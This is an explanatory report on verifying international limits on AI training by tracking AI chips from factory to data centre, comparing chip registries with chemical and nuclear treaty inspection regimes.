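# Verifying limits on AI training by monitoring the supply of AI chips

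## AI chips, training compute and what a verifier must show

Monitoring the supply of AI chips is a proposed way to check that nobody breaks an agreed limit on AI training. Training the largest AI models takes very long calculations on thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Researchers worried about catastrophic risks have drafted several international agreements that would ban, license or monitor the largest of these calculations, but no such agreement is in force. Any government that signed one would want evidence that the other parties were complying. The most direct evidence is AI companies' code, data and records of what their computers have been doing, which the companies guard as trade secrets and governments increasingly treat as matters of national security.

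*Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief for policymakers from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, gives the basic argument for monitoring chips: people can copy data and algorithms endlessly, but computing power comes from physical objects that can be detected, counted and withheld. It is harder to say how much a verifier (whoever has to check compliance) could establish from the chips alone.

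### Training and inference

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers (matrices). Examples include Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early and detailed design for chip monitoring, distinguishes these from gaming GPUs, which have slower links to other chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, gives two features by which an inspector could recognise a current AI chip: a large amount of high-bandwidth memory, and circuits specialised for multiplying matrices. Excluding gaming hardware spares ordinary people from surveillance, but Shavit acknowledges that consumer chips and older untracked accelerators can still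 train some models, so this kind of monitoring cannot detect training runs below a certain size.

Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that its behaviour depends on. The chips process a batch of data, calculate how each parameter should change to reduce the model's errors, apply the changes, and repeat the process thousands or millions of times. When many chips share the job, they have to exchange results at every step, so a training cluster also depends on the links between them.

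Inference is the running of the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. It needs far less traffic between chips than training does. Most AI chips can do both, and an owner can switch them from one to the other without moving any hardware. This is the main difficulty for a verifier, but the difference in traffic also offers a way to limit chips to inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The outside connections are fast enough for the text that inference produces but too slow for the updates that a large training run must exchange.

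The distinction between training and inference is also less clear than it was. Developers now do a good deal of training after the main run. They have a model generate many answers, which is inference, and adjust the model according to how good the answers are. Scher and Thiergart consider only the main run, called "pre-training", but acknowledge that an agreement may later have to cover the training that follows it.

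### How many chips a training run takes

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, and a chip's speed is the number of these it performs each second, FLOP/s. The total follows from four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips achieve. It stays well below 1 because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and because hardware fails.

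Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU that has become the field's standard of comparison, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s. At an assumed 40 per cent utilisation, one chip contributes about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). Dividing the size of a run by that figure gives the number of chips needed to finish it in 100 days. The last column gives the number needed for a run that lasts a year.

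| Training compute | H100s needed over 100 days | H100s needed over 365 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | about 290 | about 80 |
| 10^25 FLOP | about 2,900 | about 790 |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 29,000 | about 7,900 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | about 145,000 | about 40,000 |

A single H100 would need about 7,900 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. Developers therefore link thousands of chips and run them for weeks or months. Such a cluster requires a building, a power supply and a large purchase order, all of which leave traces.

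A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which an agreement bans, licenses or monitors a training run. A developer can reach it with fewer chips by training for longer. The number of chips determines the rate of computation, but the total also depends on how long the chips run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of enforcement methods, notes that an agreement can state its threshold either as a total, in FLOP, or as a rate, in FLOP/s.

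Two of the inputs, utilisation and peak speed, are also less certain than the table suggests. Utilisation depends on engineering skill, so a cautious verifier would assume the highest utilisation a cheat could reach, which lowers the number of chips needed. Peak speed depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. The H100 runs at about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and roughly twice that with 8-bit ones. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public dataset from a research institute that tracks computing trends, converts different chips to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s, so some 12,600 of them would match the 29,000 H100s in the table. A treaty that counted chips without weighting them by speed would go out of date as new products appeared.

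### Where the chips come from

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design the chips that supply the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026), which summarises Epoch's figures, puts Nvidia's share alone at more than 60 per cent. These companies mostly just design the chips. Other firms manufacture them, and the steps run in roughly this order.

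Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon discs called wafers. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes every machine that uses it. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), an economist's study of concentration along the supply chain, scores each stage on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. US agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Extreme ultraviolet lithography scores 10,000, the maximum.

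Fabrication plants then turn wafers into processors. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Yoon and colleagues, 2026) lists only Samsung and Intel as other producers of cutting-edge processors as of 2023. Press reports often give lower figures for TSMC because they cover all contract chipmaking, including parts for televisions. The market research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of this wider market at 72.5 per cent in the second quarter (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). A rival firm, Counterpoint, put it at 75 per cent for the third quarter (Lahiri, *What Is Going on With Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?*, 2026). China's largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, had 5.4 per cent in TrendForce's second-quarter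 ranking, after its sales grew by a fifth in three months (The Tribune, *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026).

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed next to the processor, so that data arrives fast enough to keep the processor busy. Three firms make essentially all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50 per cent of HBM revenue, Samsung 33 and Micron 18, according to Counterpoint figures reported by 박 (2026) in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*. Samsung may have overtaken SK hynix in the third quarter, according to a Bernstein analysis of Korean export statistics reported by 권 (2026) in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. The ranking hardly matters to a verifier, because there are still three companies to watch.

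Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory stacks into one unit. TSMC also dominates this step, with its CoWoS process. Akimitsu puts the leading firm's share at close to 90 per cent, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative at comparable scale or yield.

Contractors mount the packaged chips in servers. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), Nvidia's annual report names three of its contractors, Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet. Other chip designers have their own arrangements. The servers go to data centres, where ownership is more spread out. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The rest belongs to smaller cloud companies, AI developers, Chinese firms and many others. On Akimitsu's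 index, packaging scores 8,100, HBM 4,174 and cloud computing 1,410.

So far fewer companies make the chips than use them, which is the main reason for starting a count at the factory. Production may not stay this concentrated. Yoon and colleagues warn that registries and supply monitoring depend on a concentration that China is spending heavily to escape, and they describe the opportunity as time-limited. The assessments they cite differ on China's progress. One puts its chipmaking generations behind in key segments, while another has its newest chips approaching parity with recent Western designs.

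### Three claims that need different evidence

A government that says it is keeping to a threshold of 10^26 FLOP could be asking others to believe that they know where its chips are, that those chips did not carry out a forbidden training run, or that it does not have enough chips to carry one out.

Location is the most concrete of these, but a chip's owner, site and user can each be in a different place. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they train on and rent it from cloud companies. A company based in one country may also build its data centres in another. A chip registry, which records each chip's identity, owner and location from manufacture to destruction, would show who owns a chip and where it is, but not who is using it. Scher and Thiergart would begin with declarations and physical inspection, or with records from the fabrication plants,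 and then use cameras or tamper-resistant features on the chips to make sure none had been moved.

A verifier can know where a chip is without knowing what it computed last month. Non-training verification means showing that known chips did not contribute to a run above the threshold. Scher and Thiergart treat it as a separate goal from verifying location and judge it difficult. In the approach they call compute accounting, a data centre declares how its chips have been used, lets the verifier confirm enough of the declarations, and then argues that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. On the table's assumptions, a run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 2.9 million chip-days. An owner of 100,000 H100s has 10 million chip-days available every hundred days, and to rule out such a run would have to prove that at least 71 per cent of them were idle or put to innocent use. A registry would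 supply only the 10 million total, so the owner would need other evidence of how the chips were used.

The last claim is about capacity. A country with only 5,000 H100s would need about 580 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, whatever its intentions, and a verifier can know that without inspecting its code. The chip count sets an upper limit on how much training the country could do in a given time, and a cap on chip production would lower that limit. The limit holds only if the count covers every chip the country can use. Six sites with 5,000 chips each could finish the same run in a little over three months if they trained as one cluster. Scher and Thiergart expect a cheat to try something like this, since techniques for spreading training over many sites keep improving. The count must also include chips rented abroad and undeclared chips.

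A chip count alone can set an upper limit on how much training an owner could have done. It can also show where the chips are, if somebody has checked the address listed for each entry. It cannot show that a large, fully declared data centre was not used for a forbidden training run. This matters little for owners of small holdings, who have too few chips for such a run. But the companies and states that matter most have many times the chips a forbidden run would need, so a verifier also needs evidence of how they used them. Shavit's design therefore has three parts. Supply-chain monitoring is meant to stop owners from hiding chips and declaring too few, the chips keep logs of their own activity, and owners provide training records that an inspector can test against those logs.

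### What makes an audit intrusive

Chip counting is appealing largely because it would avoid intrusive audits, which are checks that give outsiders access to a company's or state's code, data, model weights (the trained parameters), workloads or sensitive sites. The clearest example is reading a developer's training code. Rerunning part of a training job to confirm a declaration is also intrusive, unless both sides trust the computers that do it.

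Physical inspection is harder to classify as intrusive or not. Inspectors who count chips and install cameras in a commercial data centre learn little about the models inside, but the same visit to a military site is intrusive. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that basic facts such as location and computing capacity could leak strategically sensitive information, so even a chip count gives up some secrecy. The 128-chip groups fall in between, since they require physical access and continued monitoring of the hardware but no access to the code. Whether a scheme avoids intrusive audits therefore depends partly on whose premises the inspectors enter. Counting chips at the factory puts most of the burden on a few manufacturers, while checking declared workloads puts it on the AI companies and the states behind them.

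### Four positions

Those who have thought about monitoring divide, roughly, into four camps.

- Count the chips: a registry that starts at the factory, modelled on the way the chemical weapons treaty sorts chemicals into schedules with set duties for each, could do most of the verifying with little access to AI companies.
- Restrict production: since a registry leaves its owners free to train on what they hold, governments should cap the number of AI chips made or change their design so that they are poor at large-scale training.
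- Add checks inside data centres: the existing stock of chips is already large enough for forbidden runs many times over, so a verifier must also learn something about what the chips are doing.
- Give up on compute as the measure: the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling, and a threshold that catches every dangerous model today will miss some of them later.

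## How chemical and nuclear treaties monitor scarce inputs

The Chemical Weapons Convention, the usual model for a tiered count of chips, entered into force in 1997 and now binds nearly every country. Many of the ingredients of chemical weapons are also used to make plastics, inks, pesticides and medicines, which no government would have agreed to give up. The drafters therefore sorted chemicals into three lists, called schedules. A chemical's schedule determines how much of it a plant can handle before the government must declare the plant, which countries may buy it and how closely inspectors check the plant. Nuclear treaties face a similar problem, because uranium and plutonium fuel power stations as well as bombs. Their inspectors check accounts of the material, much as auditors check warehouse stock.

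### The schedules and the plants outside them

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. The Verification Annex of OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* contains the detailed rules. A chemical's place in the schedules depends on its toxicity, its history as a weapon and its usefulness to industry, according to the US rules reposted in vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*.

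Schedule 1 contains weapons such as sarin and mustard gas, and a few chemicals that can be turned into them in one step. A country may hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medicine or protection against chemical attack. It must produce all but small quantities at a single facility, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres. Inspectors visit the facility systematically and monitor it with instruments. Both governments must give the OPCW 30 days' notice before almost any transfer abroad, and the recipient may not pass the chemical on to a third country.

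Schedule 2 covers chemicals that are important ingredients of weapons but that industry also uses in moderate amounts. Sites that produce, process or consume them must report. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was used as a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Only sites that produce them must report, and they can give their output in broad ranges, the highest of which is "above 100,000 tonnes".

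Most chemical plants make no scheduled chemicals, but many could switch to making them. Governments must therefore also list "other chemical production facilities", which are plants that make large amounts of unscheduled organic chemicals. The output threshold for listing is lower for compounds that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, because nerve agents and mustard gas contain these elements. Sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt.

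| Tier | Declaration (yearly amounts) | Routine inspection (yearly amounts) | Exports to non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | All production, except at laboratories making under 100 g for research or medicine | Every declared facility | Banned |
| Schedule 2 | Above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Above 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | Banned since 2000 |
| Schedule 3 | Above 30 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes | Allowed with an end-use certificate |
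| Other facilities | Above 200 tonnes at a site, or 30 tonnes at one plant of a compound with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Above 200 tonnes in either case | No special rule |

An end-use certificate is a promise from the buyer's government that the chemical will be used only for permitted purposes and will stay in the country. It lists the quantity, the use and the final user.

For Schedule 2 chemicals, the declaration threshold is one-tenth of the inspection threshold (UK government, 2025). The OPCW therefore knows about many sites that are still too small to inspect, and can see them growing. A chip registry could likewise set its reporting threshold well below the number of chips needed for a forbidden run.

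### One chemical's path through the system

Thiodiglycol is a Schedule 2 chemical that manufacturers use in inks and textile dyeing. It is also one chemical step away from mustard gas. Suppose a plant in one member state makes 40 tonnes of it in a year and sells 15 tonnes to an ink maker in another. The duty to declare starts at one tonne and inspections start at ten, so both companies must declare their sites, and both sites are subject to inspection.

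At least 60 days before the year begins, each government declares what it expects its site to produce or consume. Within 90 days after the year ends, it declares what the site actually produced or consumed. The declarations give the site's address, the building, the plant's capacity, the purpose of the chemical and the countries to which the producer exported it.

Inspectors can then arrive at either site with 48 hours' notice and stay for up to 96 hours. They compare the company's records with the declaration, examine the pipes and storage areas around the reaction vessels, and take samples to check for undeclared chemicals. They look for mustard gas or any other Schedule 1 chemical, for production that does not match the declared amounts, and for thiodiglycol that has gone elsewhere. Once the ink maker has mixed its 15 tonnes into a product that contains only a low concentration of the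 chemical, the duty to declare generally ends, because nobody could easily recover it.

The two governments also report their national imports and exports, broken down by partner country, so the OPCW has two figures for the same trade. If one country declares 15 tonnes of exports and the other 12 tonnes of imports, someone has to explain the difference. Such mismatches were common enough to need their own rules. According to the WTO (World Trade Organization), member states lacked a shared understanding of "import" and "export", so in 2008 they agreed, for declarations only, to define an import as a physical movement from one country's territory into another's. OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2013) added an annex on resolving the discrepancies.

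A chip registry could use the same double entry, with the seller and the buyer each reporting a shipment. Experience with chemical treaties suggests that many of the first mismatches would come from inconsistent definitions. A chip that leaves Taiwan, is installed in a server in Mexico and is then rented out in an American data centre could easily be recorded under three countries. Double entry also fails when the buyer and seller agree to leave out the same shipment.

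### Inspection on a sliding scale

The schedules mainly determine how much inspection each site receives. Most declared industrial sites are eligible for inspection, according to the British energy department's guidance for companies (DESNZ, 2016). Inspections are shorter and less thorough in the lower tiers. At a Schedule 3 site, inspectors must give 120 hours' notice, can stay for only 24 hours, and can see company records only if the host government agrees.

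Routine inspections are also rare. No site in Schedule 2, Schedule 3 or the residual class can receive more than two a year. For Schedule 3 and the residual class together, a country's annual total cannot exceed three plus 5 per cent of its declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 1,000 such sites would receive at most 20 inspections a year, so the average site would be inspected no more than once every 50 years. Inspectors choose these sites partly at random, so a cheat cannot be sure that a given plant will escape inspection in any one year, though it probably would.

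This is a precedent for graded intrusion, but it gives little support to the idea that a list of controlled items can replace access to the places that use them. The Biological Weapons Convention is closer to that idea, since it has no formal inspections and relies on states to report on themselves. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme under the convention until defectors exposed the programme, according to a comparison of five security agreements in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024).

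### The chemical treaty's record

The treaty provides challenge inspections for undeclared sites. Any member can demand one almost anywhere in another member's territory. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border. It cannot refuse the inspection, but it may cover sensitive equipment and negotiate what the team sees. The OPCW's Executive Council can block a request only by a three-quarters majority.

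In the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years, no government requested a challenge inspection. A government that requests one has to name a site and explain its suspicion, which may reveal how its spies work, and it will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. The power to request inspections may still have deterred some violations, but nobody can tell how well it would work against a state determined to hide something. A chip treaty that used challenge inspections to find undeclared clusters would therefore rely on an untested part of the chemical system.

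Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. Inspectors kept finding gaps in the declaration, and Syria repeatedly amended it. A joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW found that Syria's air force used sarin in 2017, and the treaty's members eventually suspended some of Syria's rights. Inspectors did well at destroying what Syria declared, but they could not establish that the declaration was complete.

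The lists can also become outdated. Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War, but the agents were still not on any schedule in March 2018, when attackers used one against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. The members then added them to Schedule 1, with effect from June 2020. Using a Novichok as a weapon was already illegal, because the treaty bans any toxic chemical intended for that purpose. Until 2020, though, the rules that require plants to declare scheduled chemicals did not cover Novichoks. Chip designers release new products every year or so, so a registry that listed products by name and took two years to update would always miss the newest ones.

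### How nuclear inspectors keep accounts

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. The system concentrates on uranium and plutonium because obtaining them is the hardest step in making a bomb. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines the system as a model for AI treaties.

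The IAEA plans its checks around the significant quantity, its estimate of the material needed for one weapon. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Critics argue that a weapon could need only between a half and an eighth as much. Inspectors return every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material, in its current form, into a weapon.

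At each visit they compare the books with what they find. The calculation is a material balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts and production − shipments and losses − closing stock

Suppose a plant that processes spent fuel begins the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. According to its records, it should have 600 kg left, but inspectors measure 570 kg. The missing 30 kg is nearly four significant quantities. But the gap may just be measurement error, since much of the plutonium is dissolved in liquid or stuck in pipes, and a 1 per cent error on 8,000 kg is 80 kg. Inspectors could not tell from the balance alone whether someone had stolen the 30 kg or the plant had never had it.

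Inspectors therefore do not rely on the balance alone. They put seals and cameras on stored material so that they need not remeasure what nobody has touched, and they check building plans for hidden exits. They also make quick checks on many containers to catch a state that takes a lot from a few, and measure a random sample precisely to catch one that takes a little from each. The IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material.

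This has worked well at declared sites. Baker found no case in about 50 years of a state trying to divert a significant quantity from a facility under these comprehensive safeguards. The accounts can also expose a false declaration, as they did when inspectors first went to North Korea in the early 1990s and found that it had separated more plutonium than it had admitted. The discovery did not stop North Korea from building a bomb, because the IAEA can report a violation but governments have to decide how to respond.

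### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq came close to making a nuclear weapon while IAEA inspectors were checking its declared material. Part of the secret programme operated in buildings next to the ones they visited. Iraq's accounts for the declared buildings were correct, so checking them did not reveal the work in the others. The agency learned how far the programme had got only after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in 1991.

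According to the historians Baker cites, the negotiators who designed the original system left this gap for several reasons. They expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, and they thought most countries could not build a complete nuclear industry on their own. They also believed that states would not let inspectors roam their territory, and that inspectors had no good way to find a hidden plant anyway. The assumption that most countries could not build a nuclear industry alone was reasonable at the time, but it did not last. Its counterpart today is the belief that only a few companies can make advanced AI chips.

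Governments responded to Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program with the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA adopted in 1997. A state that signs it must also report on uranium mines, centrifuge factories, nuclear research and other buildings at its nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit these places on 24 hours' notice or less. With some qualifications, they can also take samples anywhere in the country, wiping surfaces with a cloth to pick up particles of nuclear material.

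Baker concludes that this stronger system has had no known major failure but has rarely been tested. The older safeguards missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Iran was the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme while under the Additional Protocol, and samples from three undeclared sites there revealed uranium particles that the government struggled to explain. The agency still depends on national intelligence services to tell it where to look. It can also take years to reach conclusions. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether undeclared activities existed in 60 of the 132 countries with both kinds of agreement in force.

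The fix was also slow and incomplete, because the protocol is a separate agreement that each country had to accept individually, and many never have. If a chip treaty began with declared data centres and postponed the search for hidden ones, countries might likewise be slow to accept that search, or never accept it.

### Chips beside chemicals and fissile material

| | Scheduled chemicals | Plutonium and enriched uranium | AI chips |
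|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | By weight, sometimes in broad ranges | Fuel assemblies one by one, powders and liquids by measurement | One by one, by serial number |
| Lifespan | Usually until a plant turns them into something else | Thousands of years or more | Several years of service |
| Civilian volume | Up to 100,000 tonnes or more a year at one site | Fuel for hundreds of power reactors | Millions of chips a year |
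| Producers | Thousands of plants | Mines and plants in many countries | A few designers and manufacturers |
| Traces when hidden | Residues | Radiation and stray particles | Heat and power use, but only while running |

Chips are easier to count than chemicals or nuclear material. Each chip is either present or missing, so counting them avoids the measurement error that occurs at plutonium plants, and serial numbers show which chips are missing. Random sampling also works well. Suppose a country declares a million H100s but has secretly moved 29,000 of them, enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run in 100 days. If inspectors picked 80 serial numbers at random and checked for those chips, they would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. They would need access to every declared site and a way to tell real chips from dummies. Sampling also can't detect chips that were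 never declared.

The short life of AI chips also helps verification. Plutonium that a state leaves out of its first declaration remains a problem indefinitely, but undeclared chips wear out and become a smaller share of the world's computing capacity as production grows. Their shrinking share is less reassuring if the training threshold is fixed, because an old chip can contribute to a run of 10^26 FLOP for as long as it works. A registry would also need proof that chips had been destroyed, or owners could report working chips as scrap.

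The biggest advantage of monitoring AI chips is that inspectors can start at a handful of factories, whereas chemical industry inspectors have to deal with thousands of plants. Chips are harder to track once they leave the factory, because there are millions of them and a person can carry one. A hidden uranium enrichment plant scatters particles that inspectors may detect later. A warehouse that held chips last month looks like any other warehouse, and Baker sees no obvious equivalent of those particles for AI.

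The most important difference is that misusing AI chips leaves the inventory unchanged. A state that wants to make a bomb from its declared plutonium has to remove it from where inspectors expect it. A company that wants to make mustard gas from thiodiglycol has to use up the chemical, and the reaction leaves residues. But after someone trains a forbidden model on declared chips, inspectors will still find every chip in its rack with the right serial number, and the owner can start another run. A chip inventory that matches the declaration is therefore evidence only that nobody has moved the chips, whereas a matching nuclear inventory is also evidence about how the material was used.

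A significant quantity is also harder to define for chips. For plutonium it is eight kilograms, however often inspectors visit. For chips it depends on the time between inspections, because a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 29,000 H100s to finish in 100 days but only about 7,900 to finish in a year. The threshold therefore has to be lower if inspectors can rule out a forbidden run only once a year. It also cannot apply to each site separately, as the chemical treaty's threshold does, because data centres can combine their chips over a network, whereas a plant with half a tonne of thiodiglycol has to ship it to combine it with another plant's stock.

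Missiles are physically more similar to chips. Under several treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) told each other where their nuclear missiles were, and some of these treaties identified missiles by serial number. At three missile assembly plants, teams of 30 foreign monitors lived nearby and, without entering the plant, checked everything leaving it that was large enough to be a banned missile. This is the nearest precedent for counting chips at the factory gate. The later New START treaty dropped the practice, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful. Verification was easier for missiles because the treaties limited how many each side had, so finding too many proved a violation. A limit on training allows the chips and forbids one way of using them, so the missile precedent would fit a cap on the chips themselves much better.

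### What AI researchers have taken from the treaties

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) applies the chemical model mainly to the equipment and materials for making chips. It proposes an international body, possibly modelled on the IAEA or the OPCW, with a three-tier register. The top tier includes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines and chip-design software; the middle tier, specialised gases and the masks that carry circuit patterns; and the lowest, machines for advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Companies would declare their holdings and transfers, and inspectors would audit suppliers and factories.

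This only partly resembles the chemical schedules. The treaty's tiers reflect how dangerous a chemical is and how much industry needs it, and each has its own thresholds and inspection rules. Al Ramiah and colleagues mostly group items by their place in the production process, and they describe the same declarations, audits and penalties for all three tiers. Design software is poorly suited to any such list because a thief can copy it without reducing the owner's stock. Lithography machines are much better suited because they are enormous and need regular maintenance, and only one company makes the most advanced type.

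They also describe their penalties, which include cutting violators off from controlled components, as mirroring the OPCW's, but the chemical treaty's penalties are weaker. Its members can suspend a violator's rights, recommend joint measures or take the matter to the UN Security Council, but no rule automatically cuts off the violator's supply. If a chip treaty did cut off supplies, its power would come from the fact that a few companies control the equipment, which has never been true of the chemical industry.

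Baker, who did most of his research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team, concludes with "qualified optimism". He takes governments' main objections to nuclear inspections, which were secrecy, cost and the lack of legal precedent, and asks whether AI would raise worse problems. On secrecy, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and under New START the United States and Russia let inspectors count warheads under soft covers. On cost, he roughly estimates that inspecting large data centres would cost about the same as nuclear safeguards or less. The IAEA's verification budget for 2022 was about $150 million. On precedent, he notes that the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones, and he recommends starting with a limited system whose powers governments can extend quickly.

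Baker's optimism depends on technology that still needs development. He assumes that AI chips will contain mechanisms, such as a tamper-evident log, that let inspectors check what the chips have done without exposing the owner's secrets. Inspectors would count chips mainly to confirm that these mechanisms are present and intact, so his scheme offers little support for the hope that counting alone will be enough. His later paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), makes the same division explicit. It treats checking how known data centres are used and searching for hidden ones as separate tasks, and a verifier has to complete both.

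## The view that counting chips from the factory can do most of the work

The case for centring verification on a chip count is that nearly all AI chips come from a few factories, so inspectors could record every chip as it leaves and track it afterwards. This would make it hard to build up a large secret stock, and a verifier could calculate the most training each owner could do. Most of the researchers who worked out how to do this also want other checks. Shavit makes the count one of three parts of his design, and Baker calls chip accounts helpful but not sufficient.

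### Why track chips before data centres

Scher and Thiergart would monitor both chips and data centres. Data centres are larger and harder to move, but Scher and Thiergart expect chips to be the more reliable target, mainly because a cheat can split a training run among many small sites. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and they think a state that already had the chips could hide a site of that size.

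Getting the chips would be much harder. Fewer than 20 plants fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart, who rely partly on work by Sastry and colleagues (2024) on supply chain concentration. Shavit's 2023 count is fewer than two dozen and includes plants that use somewhat older processes.

A rule about buildings would also cover many that have nothing to do with AI. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that AI used less than a fifth of data centres' electricity. Inspectors required to visit every medium or large data centre would spend much of their time at sites without AI chips, some of which run governments' classified networks. A registry of AI chips' owners and locations would avoid most of these visits, and Scher and Thiergart judge that governments could set one up in less than a year.

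### From the factory to the scrapyard

Shavit would have a group of governments run the registry, which he calls a chip-owner directory, on behalf of everyone who needs to verify compliance. The same group would check that new chips contain the hardware for his logging system, which records snapshots of a chip's memory. Baker describes the inspections in more detail, as evidence that chips can be reliably accounted for and not as a policy recommendation.

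The count begins with what each factory declares it has made. Baker suggests putting instruments on the chipmaking machines or their power supply, monitoring what the factory buys, and checking shipments at the gate. Inspectors would also compare the building with its plans to find hidden rooms and undeclared machines.

Verifying a factory's output requires several sources of data because chip factories always discard some of what they make. In an invented example, a plant processes 10,000 wafers with 60 chips on each and declares that 70 per cent of the chips work, or 420,000. If 75 per cent actually work, the plant has 30,000 undeclared chips, about enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. A count of wafers would not reveal them.

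Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory and a place on a packaging line. If each takes six stacks of memory, 420,000 processors need 2.52 million stacks. If the memory companies' sales records showed 2.7 million, the surplus would be enough for the other 30,000 processors. To hide it, the plant would need matching false records from companies in other countries. But some surplus is innocent, because packaging ruins some units, so inspectors would have to count the rejects and watch someone destroy them.

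Each chip then needs a unique identifier. Manufacturers often burn a serial number into the chip, which inspectors can read from the outside or electronically. Packaging is less concentrated than fabrication, so Shavit wants secure transport for the wafers and for the processors cut from them. If any go missing, the last holder is responsible. When a finished chip reaches its buyer, the registry links its serial number to the buyer, who must report any later sale or damage.

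*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes further by also registering how the chips are connected, because unconnected chips cannot train a large model. Owners' governments must give 14 days' notice before any chip moves, even within a country. For a transfer abroad, both governments must agree on the route, custody and receipt with the treaty's technical body. Baker would allow data-centre chips only in factories, data centres, storage sites and destruction plants, or in transit between them for a limited time.

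Much of this work is ordinary record-keeping. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in the magazine Asterisk, compares a chip registry to existing registries for cars and company shares. But states may have strong reasons to falsify a chip registry, so inspectors have to check it.

Inspectors would choose serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. Baker anticipates that an operator might, for example, claim that a missing chip left the day before, so he would require sites to keep each chip for a minimum period. The operator could also move chips from room to room ahead of the inspection, so some inspectors would watch the exits.

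Fake hardware is another risk. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors allege that men linked to the server maker Super Micro set up dummy servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for real ones already smuggled to China. Avellar and Grunewald describe the case in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) and suggest using serial numbers as a quick screen. To confirm a chip's identity, inspectors would turn it on and have it answer a cryptographic challenge.

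Inspectors would not always have to enter the data centre. Shavit would let owners send the selected chips to a neutral site, after removing any storage that holds sensitive data. Avellar and Grunewald propose a version for American export controls, in which an owner has perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send a chip to a nearby US embassy or similar office. The disruption would be small, because data centres already replace failed chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs, which found that about 0.45 per cent needed replacing each year.

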